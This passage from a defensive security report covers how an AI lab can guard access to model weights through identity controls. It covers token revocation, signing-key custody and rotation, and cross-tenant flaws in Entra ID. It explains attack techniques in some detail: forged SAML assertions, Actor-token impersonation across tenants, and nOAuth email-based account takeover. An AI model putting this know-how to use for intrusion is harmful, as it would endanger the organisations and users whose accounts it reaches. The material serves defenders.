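CAE covers only a small share of Microsoft's cloud services. ERNW obtained readable access tokens for 740 Microsoft services and found that 33 of them, about 4.5%, supported it. Azure Storage, which holds files, and Azure Key Vault, which holds encryption keys, showed no sign of support. An AI lab that kept model weights in Azure would want fast revocation in both. Coverage is growing slowly. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026) notes that Microsoft added Power Platform, its tools for building business applications, in August.

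Even where a service supports CAE, a client can request an ordinary token instead of a revocable one. ERNW saw some of Microsoft's own apps do this. A thief with an unbound refresh token can do it too, so CAE is much weaker without Token Protection. CAE also doesn't cover guest accounts. Microsoft says changes to group membership can take up to a day to reach applications, so removing a suspect from a privileged group is not a quick way to contain them.

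Revocable tokens can last up to 28 hours instead of one, and people disagree about whether this is safe. Graslie, in *Where Continuous Access Evaluation Stops Being Continuous*, argues that a long token that Entra ID can cancel is safer than a short one that it can't. ERNW replies in effect that this holds only if every relevant event triggers a cancellation, and many don't. ERNW has the better argument when a thief does nothing alarming, because the thief may then keep the token for the full 28 hours. Only seven of the 33 services issued tokens this long. Administrators can restore the normal lifetime by setting any limit on how long employees may go without logging in again.

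### Signals between companies

CAE works mainly between Microsoft's own products, and Microsoft offers no public interface for other companies' applications to receive its notices. Open standards exist for this purpose. In September 2025 the OpenID Foundation (2025) approved final versions of the Shared Signals Framework, which defines how systems send security events to one another, and the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP), which defines session events such as a revoked session, a changed credential or a device that no longer meets company rules. An identity provider could use them to notify a payroll system and a code repository from different companies that an employee's session is no longer safe.

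When an application receives an event, it decides whether to end the session, ask for a new login or do nothing. Google, IBM and Okta were among nine participants that demonstrated working versions at a conference in 2025, according to Biometric Update, but that doesn't mean the applications a company buys will act on the signals. A further specification, meant to make different companies' products work together, was still unfinished in autumn 2026. Its working group decided in September to revise it and restart the review, according to the OpenID Foundation's *Public Review Period for Proposed OpenID CAEP Interoperability Profile Final Specification* (2026). A company that relies on these signals should revoke a test session and time how long each important application takes to respond.

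### How long a thief keeps access

If an access token lasts one hour and a refresh token lasts 90 days, a thief who steals only the access token has at most an hour of access. A thief who steals the refresh token can keep getting new access tokens for 90 days and use the last one for an hour after that, for a total of 2,161 hours. If the provider extends the refresh token each time someone uses it, the thief's access may have no fixed end.

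Now suppose the security team discovers the theft and immediately revokes the refresh token. A careful thief will have renewed the access token just before, so the worst case is:

exposure = time until discovery + the shorter of (access token lifetime, revocation delay)

Event-driven revocation shortens the second part from one hour to about five minutes at the slower services that ERNW tested, or to 15 minutes at Microsoft's stated maximum.

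| Team discovers the theft after | No event-driven revocation | Revocation in 5 minutes | Revocation in 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 1 hour 10 minutes | 15 minutes | 25 minutes |
| 6 hours | 7 hours | 6 hours 5 minutes | 6 hours 15 minutes |
| 3 days | 73 hours | 72 hours 5 minutes | 72 hours 15 minutes |
| Never | 2,161 hours | 2,161 hours | 2,161 hours |

Fast revocation cuts the exposure by almost four-fifths if the team discovers the theft within ten minutes, but by little more than 1% if discovery takes three days. Binding the refresh token to the device makes a bigger difference. A thief who copies it to another machine can't use it, so they can take at most one working access token, and their access ends within an hour even if nobody notices. A company that can do only one of these projects should bind refresh tokens.

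An hour may still be too long when stolen data can't be recovered. Copying one terabyte in an hour takes a connection of about 2.2 gigabits per second, which is ordinary for a data centre, while copying it in five minutes takes about 27 gigabits per second. If a lab limited outgoing traffic from its weights environment to one gigabit per second, a thief could copy about 450 gigabytes in an hour but less than 40 in five minutes. Fast revocation and a limit on outgoing traffic therefore work better together than separately.

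### What an attacker can still do

Binding stops a thief from moving a session to another machine, but malware on the employee's own machine can still use the session by signing requests with the private key. For a malicious script inside a web application, Fett and colleagues conclude that there is "most likely no feasible defense" at this level except keeping such scripts out. But the attacker has to keep the malware running and work through a computer that the company monitors, which gives the security team a better chance of noticing the attack.

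A lab can reduce the damage by requiring a new login with a security key before any sensitive action, such as activating an administrator role. Microsoft recommends this to its customers. The employee has to touch the key, which malware can't do. However, malware can wait for the employee to log in for a legitimate reason and act then. Using separate computers for sensitive work, without email or general web browsing, makes infection less likely.

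According to ERNW, attackers can also use certain phished refresh tokens to register a new computer under the victim's name and then receive a 90-day token bound to that computer. Storm-2372, a suspected state-sponsored group with ties to Russia, has used this technique. By default, Entra ID lets ordinary employees register devices, but a lab could restrict this to IT staff. Graslie warns that revoking the user's sessions is not enough, so after any token theft the lab should also check for new devices before closing the incident.

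None of these methods helps if the attacker has the identity provider's signing key. A bound token is trustworthy only because the provider signed the statement that links it to a particular device. An attacker with the signing key can forge a token that contains the fingerprint of their own public key, then sign a valid proof for every request.

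## Custody and rotation of token-signing keys

Strong login methods, device binding and fast revocation all depend on the identity provider being the only party that can sign its tokens. The provider therefore has to keep its signing key where nobody can copy it and replace it often enough that a stolen copy soon stops working.

### How applications check a signature

A signing key has two halves. The provider makes signatures with the private key and publishes the public key, which can only check them. In RSA, a common method for signing ID tokens, the public key consists of two numbers, n and e, and the private key is a third number, d. The provider first reduces the token to a hash, h, a number that changes if anyone alters the token. Then:

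```
signing:   s = h^d mod n
checking:  s^e mod n = h
```

Here "mod n" means the remainder after dividing by n. Suppose n is 3233, e is 17 and d is 2753. A token with the hash 2790 gets the signature 65. An application that knows only n and e computes 65^17 mod 3233, gets 2790 and accepts the token. A forger needs d, and could work it out here by factoring 3233 into 61 × 53. In real keys, n usually has at least 617 digits, which makes it far too large to factor by any publicly known method.

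An OpenID Connect provider publishes its public keys as a list at a fixed web address, and a SAML provider puts them in a metadata document. Each key in the list has an identifier, and the header of each token gives the identifier of the key that signed it:

```
token header:    { "alg": "RS256", "kid": "2026-11-a" }

published list:  { "keys": [ { "kid": "2026-11-a", "kty": "RSA",
                               "use": "sig", "n": "(long number)",
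                               "e": "AQAB" } ] }
```

The application uses the identifier to find the key in the list, checks the signature with that key and then checks the other fields. Downloading the list at every login would be slow, so applications keep a copy, often for hours or a day.

Anyone who can alter the list of public keys can add their own key and sign tokens without stealing a private key. Galluzzo and Regenscheid therefore require providers to publish the list over HTTPS and to sign it where feasible. They also advise against symmetric signing, in which the same secret creates and checks signatures. Every application that can check such a token can also forge one, although using a separate secret for each application limits the damage.

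The signature is the only one of the five checks on an ID token that depends on a secret. Someone who steals the private key can sign a forged token with the correct issuer and audience, an expiry time of their choice, and the nonce from a login they started at the application. The only record of the forgery is at the application, where it looks like any other login.

### Forged SAML assertions

The security company CyberArk described this attack in *Golden SAML* (Reiner, 2017), three years before its most famous use. The name comes from the "golden ticket", an older forgery of Windows login tickets. The attacker can forge the assertion on any computer, give it any permissions, and use it even when the account requires a second factor. In some cases, the user it names doesn't have to exist in the application.

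Reiner's example was Active Directory Federation Services (AD FS), Microsoft software that companies run on their own servers to log employees in to outside applications. An attacker who controlled the account that AD FS ran under could export the key without being an administrator of the whole Windows network. Reiner also pointed out that nothing replaced the key automatically, so an attacker could keep using it for a long time.

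No vendor could fix the attack with a patch, because it doesn't exploit a flaw in SAML or in any one product. Reiner recommended watching the AD FS account more closely and replacing the key periodically, and warned that a well-executed forgery would be extremely difficult to detect.

In 2020, intruders put malicious code into SolarWinds' Orion, a program for managing IT systems, and reached thousands of organisations, including US government agencies. Galluzzo and Regenscheid report that at some of these organisations the intruders then took over administrator accounts with access to AD FS, obtained the signing certificates and forged assertions to read valuable email. The forged assertions bypassed the second factor, as Reiner had said they would.

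Moving to a cloud identity provider doesn't remove the risk. Semperis (2024), which sells identity security, described a variant called Silver SAML, in which an attacker forges assertions for applications that use a provider such as Entra ID. The risk arises when a customer generates the signing key elsewhere and uploads it, because copies may remain on an administrator's laptop or in a shared folder. The customer can avoid this by having the provider generate the key and never release it.

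### Storm-0558

In 2023, a China-based group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read other organisations' email. The key belonged to the system for consumer accounts, so it should have worked only for personal mailboxes. Microsoft's business mail service also accepted tokens signed with it, because the service verified the signature without properly checking whether the key was allowed to sign for business users. Galluzzo and Regenscheid report that the group took more than 60,000 emails from a single agency.

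According to TechTarget's *Microsoft issues first Secure Future Initiative report*, the group breached accounts at 22 organisations. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel, investigated the intrusion and criticised Microsoft for not replacing the consumer system's keys automatically. Either a correct check at the mail service or timely retirement of the key would have protected the business mailboxes.

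How the group got the key is still unclear. Galluzzo and Regenscheid say that Microsoft accidentally exposed it. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) refers only to methods "that we suspect the actor used". Without knowing how the group got the key, Microsoft had to defend against several possible routes.

### What Microsoft has changed

Microsoft has reported on these defences as part of its Secure Future Initiative, a company-wide security programme. The figures below come from three Microsoft publications: the April 2025 report; *Secure Future Initiative what's new*, which summarises the November 2025 report; and *Securing our future*, published in July 2026.

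| Change | What it protects against | Reported progress |
|---|---|---|
| Signing keys in hardware modules, with automatic replacement | Someone copies a key, or an old key stays valid | In place for Entra ID and consumer accounts by September 2024 |
| Signing services on confidential virtual machines | An intruder on the host computer reads the service's memory | Consumer service moved by April 2025; about 95% of Entra ID's signing machines by November 2025 |
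| One standard library for checking tokens | An application's own code omits a check | 90% of Entra ID tokens for Microsoft's apps in April 2025; more than 94% in November |
| Narrower scope for each key | One stolen key works in many places | "Many key types" by November 2025 |
| Stateful validation of tokens | A token that the provider never issued | "High coverage for critical tokens" by November 2025 |
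| Isolation of credentials between environments | A credential from one environment opens another | About 94% in April 2025; 98.7% in July 2026 |

The standard library most directly addresses the mistake at the mail service, but Microsoft measures its adoption by the share of tokens, not the share of applications. A rarely used service that still checks tokens with its own code barely affects the percentage, and an attacker needs only one such service. The services behind the last few percent may also be the hardest to convert.

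Microsoft has also stopped using AD FS in its own productivity environment. In August 2026, it tightened a default setting for customers who still run AD FS or something similar. *Federated sign-in validation tightens* (2026) explains that Entra ID now blocks a login if the federation settings behind it don't match the domain in the user's name. The change covers domains federated before December 2025. If a lab had bought a start-up and kept both login servers, a thief with the start-up's key could still log in as anyone at the start-up, but no longer as the lab's employees.

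### Where to keep the key

A provider can keep its private key in an ordinary file, in a software vault, in a hardware security module, or in pieces on several machines. The choice affects what an intruder who controls the server that issues tokens could do.

| Custody | Can the intruder copy the key? | Can the intruder get tokens signed? | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| File on the server | Yes | Yes | Anyone who reads the disk or a backup has the key |
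| Software vault | Usually, if the vault releases the key to the server | Yes | The vault's administrators and software become targets |
| Hardware security module | No, unless the module has a flaw or a backup is badly protected | Yes, while they can reach the module | Cost, and a limit on signatures per second |
| Threshold signing | Not from one machine | Only if enough other machines approve | Complexity; a lab would probably have to build it |

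A software vault encrypts keys and records who asks for them. Some vaults hand the key to the server, which then holds it in memory. Others sign on the server's behalf, which is safer, but the key is still in the memory of an ordinary computer. Galluzzo and Regenscheid allow software protection only for systems that the US government rates as low-impact. They require hardware protection for moderate-impact systems and a hardware security module for high-impact ones. A system that can grant access to model weights should be rated high-impact.

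A hardware security module receives a hash and returns a signature, and the key never leaves the device. This stops the sort of theft Reiner described. An intruder who takes over the issuing server can still send the module hashes of their own tokens, which it can't distinguish from hashes of legitimate tokens because a hash doesn't show who the token is for. But the intruder needs continued access to the server to keep getting signatures, and the module can count every signature it makes.

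The lab should replace the key after such an intrusion, even if it is certain that nobody copied the key, because an intruder with a few minutes of access could have the module sign tokens that expire years later. Some applications also limit a token's age. Reiner notes that Amazon's cloud rejects an assertion generated more than five minutes earlier, whatever its expiry time. But an intruder could give an assertion a future issue date and keep it until then.

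A lab can reduce this risk by protecting the program that decides what to sign as well as the key. Microsoft's move to confidential virtual machines does this, because the processor encrypts the machine's memory and an intruder who controls the host computer can't read it. Galluzzo and Regenscheid caution that this technology exposes more to attack than a dedicated module does, so it is best to use both. Delay is becoming less of a reason to avoid modules. Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) promotes Azure Integrated HSM for cloud and AI work, and Microsoft says building the chips into its servers removes the delay of contacting a separate device.

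Threshold signing divides the private key into shares. In a two-of-three arrangement, three machines each hold one share, and any two can produce a signature together without ever assembling the key. With threshold RSA, the result is an ordinary signature, so applications don't have to change. The benefit depends on how independent the machines are, because if all three run the same software under the same administrator, one flaw or stolen password may compromise them all. Each machine also has to receive the whole token and check it against its own rules, for example by refusing to sign an administrator's token without a second person's approval. If the machines sign any hash they receive, an intruder can get tokens as easily as from a single module.

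For most of a lab's applications, a hardware module and a well-protected signing service are probably enough. Threshold signing is worth considering for a key that opens the weights environment, which has few users and needs few signatures.

Providers copy signing keys to spare servers and disaster-recovery sites. These backups can undo the protections on the original key, because a thief needs only the least protected copy. Galluzzo and Regenscheid recommend encrypting each backup with another key that is kept in a hardware module, and involving at least two people when staff move keys by hand.

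### Keys that anyone can guess

Guarding a private key is useless if an attacker can work it out from the public key. In October 2026, researchers found that this was possible for eight intermediate certificates from eMudhra, an Indian company whose certificates browsers trusted to identify websites. One private key, which should have been a random 384-bit number, was the number four, according to Greig (2026) in *Indian tech company eMudhra announces withdrawal from certificate business after security incident*. Anyone could find that key by trying small numbers until one produced the published public key.

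Free Press Journal's *eMudhra Apologises After Weak Keys Expose Eight Certificate Authorities* (2026) reports eMudhra's explanation that a script error created weak keys alongside the intended ones. The company found no evidence that anyone had misused the weak keys.

These keys signed website certificates, not login tokens, but applications rely on such certificates when they download an identity provider's key list over HTTPS. An attacker who had a forged certificate for the provider's address and could intercept the download could substitute a list containing their own key. A lab should generate signing keys inside an approved module and have a separate program test each public key before publishing it.

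A sufficiently large quantum computer could also derive private keys, even well-made ones, from the public keys in use today. Microsoft aims to move its critical products to quantum-resistant methods by 2029. The change is less urgent for token signing than for encryption, because an attacker can record encrypted data now and decrypt it years later, while a forged token is useful only if applications still trust the key that signed it.

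### Planned rotation

Providers replace signing keys on a schedule so that a key stolen without anyone noticing eventually stops working. Replacing a key in one step would lock people out, because applications with an old copy of the key list would reject tokens signed with the new key, and applications with the updated list would reject unexpired tokens signed with the old one.

Suppose the provider creates a new key and starts signing with it at once. An application that downloaded the list a moment earlier may not look at it again for almost C, so it may reject genuine logins until then. The provider therefore has to publish the new key for at least C before using it. It also can't withdraw the old key at the moment of the switch, because a token that it signed just beforehand has almost L left to run. This gives:

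shortest planned rotation = C + L

If C is 24 hours and L is one hour, the rotation takes at least 25 hours. The provider should add a few minutes to each wait because computers' clocks differ.

| Hour | What happens | Keys in the list | Key that signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The provider publishes the new public key | Old and new | Old |
| 24 | The provider switches keys | Old and new | New |
| 25 | The provider removes the old key from the list and destroys every copy of its private half | New | New |
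| 49 | The last application discards its copy of the old public key | New | New |

Between hours 25 and 49, some applications may still accept a forgery made with the old key.

The December 2025 draft by Galluzzo and Regenscheid recommends using each key for at most 30 days if a cloud provider uses it for several customers, three months if it serves only one, and a year if an organisation runs its own system. A thief who copies a 30-day key on its first day of signing can forge tokens for up to 31 days and one hour, including the 25 hours after the switch to a new key. With a one-year key, the thief has slightly more than 366 days.

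The draft gives organisations that run their own systems the longest period between key changes because their keys work in fewer places. That makes sense for a typical agency, but a lab's key could expose the model weights even if it works in only one place. The SolarWinds intruders also stole keys from self-run systems. Once a lab has automated the process, changing keys weekly takes little more work than changing them yearly, and it cuts the longest time a thief could keep access with a stolen key to eight days and one hour. Frequent changes also let the lab find out which applications break when a key changes, before it has to change one in an emergency.

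Many SAML applications use a provider certificate that an administrator uploaded during setup, and never download a key list. The certificate stays in place until someone replaces it, so C has no upper limit for these applications. A lab should either keep them out of sensitive work or list them, naming someone who can change each certificate quickly.

### Emergency removal

When a provider knows that someone has stolen its key, it must remove the key from the list immediately, without waiting 25 hours, and sign with another. Applications that still have the old list keep accepting forgeries for up to C. The normal token lifetime gives no protection, because the forger chooses the expiry time.

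Replacing a stolen key also disrupts genuine users. Tokens signed with the stolen key stop working as applications update their lists of public keys, so people have to log in again. An application with an old list may also reject tokens signed with the new key. A provider can prevent these rejections by always publishing a spare public key, so that applications already have it in an emergency, and keeping the matching private key unused in a different module.

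Many applications download the list of keys again when they see an unfamiliar key identifier, and those that replace their whole copy discard the stolen key at the same time. A busy application may therefore stop accepting forged tokens within minutes, while one that nobody logs in to stays exposed for the full 24 hours. The lab can speed this up by logging in to each application once with a token signed with a key the application hasn't seen. Some software keeps each old key until that key's cache time expires, however, so restarting the most sensitive applications is safer.

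Choosing a shorter C beforehand is more reliable.

| C | Planned rotation takes at least | Forgeries work after emergency removal for up to | Downloads per application per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 25 hours | 24 hours | 1 |
| 1 hour | 2 hours | 1 hour | 24 |
| 5 minutes | 1 hour 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 288 |

Two hundred applications downloading a short list every five minutes would make 57,600 requests a day, or less than one per second, which a lab can easily handle. The main drawback is that nobody can log in if the list is unreachable for more than five minutes. Applications could keep using the old list during an outage, but then an attacker who can block the download could keep using a stolen key. For the weights environment, it seems better to accept the occasional outage.

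The eMudhra case shows that even Microsoft's emergency certificate removals can reach some computers later than others. According to Microsoft (2026), the Edge browser checks for changes to its trusted certificates shortly after it starts and every 10 hours. Windows computers connected to Microsoft's update service received the October removals automatically, but disconnected ones had to wait for a separate update on 26 October or the regular security update on 10 November. Other companies' browsers were already blocking the weak certificates by 22 October.

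Removing the key doesn't end sessions that a forger has already opened, because the application doesn't check the signature again. The lab has to end every session that began while the stolen key was valid. It also has to remove the intruder before creating a new key, or they may steal that one too. After a total loss, the lab also has to work out the order in which to replace everything.

### Matching accepted tokens against issued ones

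A forged token leaves a record at the application that accepts it but none at the provider, so defenders can look for that mismatch. The provider logs every token it issues, each application logs every token it accepts, and a separate system compares the logs. If an accepted token has no matching record at the provider, either someone forged it or a log record is missing.

The comparison should use a hash of the whole token rather than just its identifier, because a forger who has seen a genuine token could reuse its identifier in a token that names a different user. The logs should go to a system that the identity provider's administrators can't edit. Otherwise, an intruder with their privileges could add a false record that a token was issued.

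If the lab also keeps the hardware module's count of signatures, it can distinguish between several kinds of attack.

| What happened | Did the module sign it? | Does the provider have a record of issue? | Did the application accept it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine login | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Forgery with a copied key | No | No | Yes |
| Forgery that an intruder had the module sign | Yes | No | Yes |
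| Login after an intruder reset someone's second factor | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In the third case, the module has made more signatures than the provider has issued tokens, so the lab can raise an alarm before anyone uses the forgery. Matching can't detect the fourth case, because the provider did issue the token. The lab needs alerts on administrators' changes to detect that case.

Missing log records are the main practical difficulty. If a company issues a million tokens a day and loses one issuance record in 100,000, it gets ten false alarms a day, and staff may soon ignore them. At the same loss rate, a weights environment that accepts 2,000 tokens a day would have one false alarm about every 50 days, which is few enough for a lab to investigate each one properly.

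Matching logs after the fact detects a forged token but doesn't block it. An application can block it by collecting its tokens directly from the provider, or by checking each token with the provider before accepting it. Microsoft's *Secure Future Initiative identity overview* lists forged tokens among the things that stateful validation detects. Checking every token with the provider is probably practical for the few lab systems that can read weights.

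Some simpler alarms work without matching. An application can report a token whose key identifier the provider has retired, or one with a longer lifetime than the provider ever grants. Galluzzo and Regenscheid recommend an immediate alert when a token has a missing or incorrect audience. A careful forger will avoid these mistakes, but the checks take almost no effort and also catch misconfigured applications.

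## Impersonation across customers of a cloud identity platform

Anyone can open a tenant, a customer's separate space, on a shared identity platform such as Microsoft's Entra ID. An attacker can therefore get properly signed tokens without stealing a key. Customers are kept apart by the restriction that a token for one tenant shouldn't work in another. In July 2025, a researcher found a way around that restriction that probably worked against every tenant on Microsoft's main cloud.

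### How a shared platform keeps tenants apart

Entra ID signs tokens for many tenants with the same keys. Microsoft's shared list of public keys gives the issuer of such a key as a template, with a placeholder for the tenant's ID. A valid signature shows that the token came from Entra ID but not which tenant it is for, so the service that receives the token has to determine the tenant from the token's fields.

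| Field | What it identifies | What the receiving service must check |
|---|---|---|
| `aud` | The service the token is for | It is this service |
| `iss` and `tid` | The tenant that the token comes from | They agree with each other and with the tenant whose data the caller wants |
| `sub` or `oid` | The user, or a program with its own account | This user or program has permission |
| `azp` and `scp` | The application acting for the user, and what it may do | The application may do this |

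The API that receives an access token makes these checks, and the web application makes them for an ID token. Entra ID can't make them because it has already issued the token.

Applications have to read a user identifier together with its issuer, so a service should store each person's data under the tenant and user together. Microsoft also warns that an interface that checks only the tenant and the presence of a user identifier may let in every program with an account in that tenant. Some keys in the shared list are valid only for consumer accounts. Microsoft's business mail service failed to enforce that limit in the Storm-0558 attack.

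### The Actor token flaw

Dirk-jan Mollema, a security researcher, found the 2025 flaw while preparing conference talks. Mollema (2025), in *One Token to rule them all*, traces it to the way Microsoft's own services talk to one another:

1. Exchange Online, Microsoft's mail service, sometimes needs data from another Microsoft service on a user's behalf. It requests an Actor token, which Microsoft signs and which lasts 24 hours.
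2. Exchange puts the Actor token inside a second token that names the user. Nobody signs the second token.
3. The other service checks the signature on the Actor token and takes the user's identity from the unsigned one.

Anyone with an Actor token could therefore impersonate any user in the tenant to that service for a day. A customer's administrator could also get one by adding a credential to the account that represents Exchange in the customer's own tenant.

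Azure AD Graph, an old interface for managing the directory, did not check that the signed and unsigned tokens named the same tenant. That check would have kept the damage inside one tenant. Mollema changed the tenant in the unsigned token and expected a refusal, but got an error that the user didn't exist. When Mollema supplied the identifier of a real user in the other tenant, the interface returned that tenant's data.

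An attacker needed only the victim's tenant identifier, which is public, and one user's internal number. Microsoft assigned those numbers in sequence, so Mollema estimates that guessing one would have taken minutes to hours. Reading guest lists would have been faster. When a company invites an outsider into its tenant, the guest account stores the outsider's number from their home tenant, so an attacker could have used these lists to move from tenant to tenant. Mollema thinks an attacker with one Actor token could have collected, within minutes, the information needed to enter most of the world's tenants, but tested the individual steps only in tenants set up for the purpose.

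An attacker who impersonated an ordinary user could read the directory, including security policies and recovery keys for encrypted disks. One who impersonated a Global Administrator, the most powerful role in a tenant, could also create accounts, read company email and give themselves rights over anything the customer kept in Azure. If a lab stored its model weights there, those rights could have covered them too.

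Almost none of this left a record that the victim could see, because Microsoft did not log the issuing of Actor tokens and the old interface did not log reads. But changes usually did appear in the victim's audit log, under the name of the impersonated administrator. The entries also carried the display name of a Microsoft service such as Exchange, and Mollema published a search for this combination.

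| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 14 July | Mollema reports the flaw to Microsoft |
| 17 July | Microsoft deploys a fix worldwide |
| 23 July | Microsoft confirms that the fix works |
| 6 August | Microsoft stops customers' credentials from obtaining Actor tokens for the old interface |
| 4 September | Microsoft issues an advisory, numbered CVE-2025-55241 |
| 17 September | Mollema publishes the details |
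| 18 September | Microsoft changes its rating of the attack's complexity from high to low |

Microsoft's advisory, *Azure Entra ID Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability* (2025), gives the flaw the maximum severity score of 10, marks it as not exploited and requires no action from customers. Microsoft's internal monitoring found no abuse. Customers can't confirm this, because only Microsoft would have a record of someone reading their directory without changing it, if one exists.

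### Why customers' login policies did not help

Customers control logins to Entra ID mainly through Conditional Access, a set of rules about which devices, networks and login methods to accept. Entra ID applies these rules when someone requests a token. The attacker in Mollema's scenario got an Actor token from their own tenant, where they set the rules, and wrote the rest of the credential themselves. They never requested a token from the victim's tenant, so Entra ID never applied the victim's rules.

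The other defences fail for similar reasons. Passkeys protect logins, but this impersonation involved no login. Storing signing keys in hardware makes no difference when the signature is genuine. Nobody could revoke an Actor token during its 24-hour lifetime. Comparing issued tokens with accepted ones would in principle have exposed the impersonation, but customers would have needed both logs from Microsoft, which kept neither in a form they could use. Mollema concludes that no setting could have protected a tenant.

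Customers could still limit what an attacker did next. An alert on every new Global Administrator would probably have caught an attacker who created one, but not an attacker who only read the directory.

### Applications that match people by email address

Applications can break the separation between tenants even when Entra ID works as designed. On 20 June 2023, the authentication company Descope disclosed an error it called nOAuth, in which an application identifies users by the email address in their token.

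Entra ID lets a tenant's administrator put any email address on a user's account without proving ownership, partly to support guests. An attacker can assign a lab employee's address to a user in their own tenant, then choose "Log in with Microsoft" at a vulnerable application. The token Microsoft issues is genuine and correctly identifies the attacker's tenant, but the application ignores the tenant and logs the attacker in to the account with the matching address. If the application merges accounts that share an address, the attack works even against someone who has never had a Microsoft account.

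Descope found the error in applications including a design tool with millions of monthly users. Two companies that supply login systems also merged accounts this way, which exposed any of their customers that offered sign-in with Microsoft. Since June 2023, Entra ID has by default omitted unverified email addresses from tokens for newly registered applications. However, developers can override this default, and some older applications still receive unverified addresses.

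Eric Woodruff, an identity architect at Semperis, tested whether the problem had gone away. He started with the 104 applications in Microsoft's gallery that let anyone sign up, out of 1,017 that used OpenID Connect. Nine were vulnerable, including a human resources system, and Semperis published the result in June 2025. That autumn, Woodruff tested 38 more and found two that were vulnerable. One of them had permission to read and send its users' Microsoft 365 email, so an attacker who took over an account in that application could send messages as the victim.

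Of the 142 applications, 11 were vulnerable, or about 8%. A company that used ten applications like these would have a 55% chance of using at least one that was vulnerable. The sample leaves out products sold only through a sales team, which may be vulnerable more or less often.

The lab's own second factors and Conditional Access rules don't apply, because the attacker logs in through a different tenant. Woodruff found that some vulnerable vendors held security certifications, and some wrongly believed they had fixed the problem. A lab should therefore test each important application itself, using two tenants and accounts that it owns. It can also check the application's log for logins that don't appear in Entra ID's sign-in log. Entra ID's log omits the `sub` identifier, so the lab has to match entries by username or email address.

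Microsoft rated Woodruff's second report as moderate and closed the case in December 2025, while Semperis calls the risk severe. Both ratings are defensible, because an attacker gets one person's account in one application, far less than a Global Administrator's access, but customers can do little except stop using the application or press its vendor for a fix.

### Applications that admit any tenant

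A developer who registers an application with Entra ID chooses whether it serves one tenant or many. If it serves many, Entra ID will issue tokens for it to people from any organisation, and the application itself must check whether each person's organisation is allowed. An internal tool with this setting but without that check would admit anyone with a work account at any company that uses Entra ID.

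A lab can avoid this by registering internal tools for a single tenant, so that the issuer in every token must exactly match that tenant's. A product that serves several organisations should keep a list of permitted tenants and identify each user by tenant and permanent ID.

| Error | Missing check | What an attacker can reach | Who can fix it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor token flaw | The signed token comes from the tenant whose data the caller wants | Everything the victim's tenant controls | Microsoft |
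| nOAuth | The permanent identifier matches, not just the email address | One person's account in one application, and any access it has to other services | The application's developer |
| Open multi-tenant application | The user's tenant is on a permitted list | Whatever the application shows a new user | The application's developer |

### How rare these flaws are, and how fast repairs come

Defenders of shared platforms can argue that flaws like the one Mollema found are rare and that the vendor fixes them for every customer at once. Microsoft fixed this one for all tenants within three days of the report, whereas a flaw in software that companies run themselves stays open at each company until someone there installs the update.

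The claim of rarity is weaker. Besides Mollema's, Microsoft disclosed at least five flaws in Entra ID with severity scores above 9 between October 2025 and September 2026:

- In October 2025, it disclosed a missing authentication check, which has a score of 9.8 in Exploit Intel's *CVE-2025-59246* (2025).
- Microsoft's *Azure Entra ID Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability* (2026) describes a fault in authorization, with a score of 9.3.
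- In April 2026 came a spoofing flaw in the component that manages access packages, with a score of 10, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *Microsoft Entra ID Entitlement Management Spoofing Vulnerability (CVE-2026-35431)* (2026).
- In August, Microsoft (2026) announced a flaw, also scored 10, that let outsiders run their own code in Entra ID without logging in.
- In September came a way to bypass authentication, which STAR Labs' *Microsoft Entra ID* (2026) lists with a score of 9.1 and no known exploitation.

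Microsoft's own researchers found the August flaw. The company first marked it as exploited, then withdrew that label a day later without an immediate explanation (Jones, 2026, *Microsoft discloses maximum severity flaw in Entra ID*). The advisories are so brief that it's hard to tell which of the five flaws would have let an attacker cross from one tenant to another. They also don't show that Microsoft's platform is weaker than Google's or Okta's, since Microsoft publishes them for transparency after it has already fixed the flaws.

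A flaw that is repaired quickly may also have existed for a long time before anyone reported it. The flaw Mollema found went unnoticed throughout Microsoft's Secure Future Initiative, as Practical 365 points out. In November 2026, Microsoft confirmed that attackers had exploited a flaw in Entra Connect Health, a service that monitors customers' own login servers. According to *Microsoft Confirms Entra Connect Health Flaw Exposed Admin Emails and Tenant Data* (Faisal, 2026), Microsoft introduced the flaw on 23 July, discovered it on 9 November and fixed it on 19 November. It was open for 119 days, including the ten Microsoft took to fix it.

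The attackers could read administrators' email addresses and basic details of tenants, but could not change anything. *Microsoft admits hackers accessed customers' private data* (Okunytė, 2026) warns of phishing against the organisations affected. *Angreifer lesen Konfigurationsdaten von Microsoft-Kunden aus* (Netzwoche, 2026) reports that the number of organisations the attackers reached is unclear.

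The reply still holds for most companies but is weaker for a lab. A thief limited to one gigabit per second could copy about 32 terabytes in three days, which is probably more than enough for a frontier model. The three days also start only when somebody reports the flaw.

### What a second tenant protects against

A lab would benefit from putting its most sensitive systems in a second Entra ID tenant with its own administrators and stricter rules. If a caller tricks an employee in the main tenant, or an intruder takes over an administrator's account there, the second tenant is unaffected as long as it doesn't trust the first. The lab should also avoid guest accounts between the two, which Mollema's attack could have used to move from one tenant to the other.

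But both tenants run on the same software and rely on the same signing keys, so a platform-wide flaw exposes both at once. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Suppose a lab requires a login from each of n tenants before anyone can read the weights. Let p be the yearly chance that an attacker gets into a tenant through a weakness of its own, and q the chance that they get into all of them through the platform. If the tenants' own weaknesses are independent, then:

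chance of reaching the weights = q + (1 − q) × pⁿ

With made-up values of 5% for p and 0.5% for q, the chance is about 5.5% with one tenant, 0.75% with two and 0.51% with three. Adding a second tenant lowers the chance a great deal, but a third hardly changes it, because no number of tenants brings it below q. Nobody knows the real value of q, but the disclosures since 2025 make it hard to treat as zero.

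Microsoft runs separate national clouds for customers such as governments. These have their own signing keys, so Mollema thinks an attack from the public cloud was unlikely to work there. But an attacker with a tenant in the same national cloud probably could have used the flaw.

To get below q, a lab needs a check that the vendor's platform can't satisfy by itself. The weights environment could require a security key that staff have registered directly with it, and enforce two-person approval itself. The lab could also get that check from another vendor or run its own provider. Even then, a Global Administrator in Entra ID can grant themselves rights over the tenant's Azure storage and bypass the check. If the weights are in Azure, the lab should encrypt them and keep the decryption keys where no tenant administrator can reach them.

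## Control of Active Directory and the path into Entra ID

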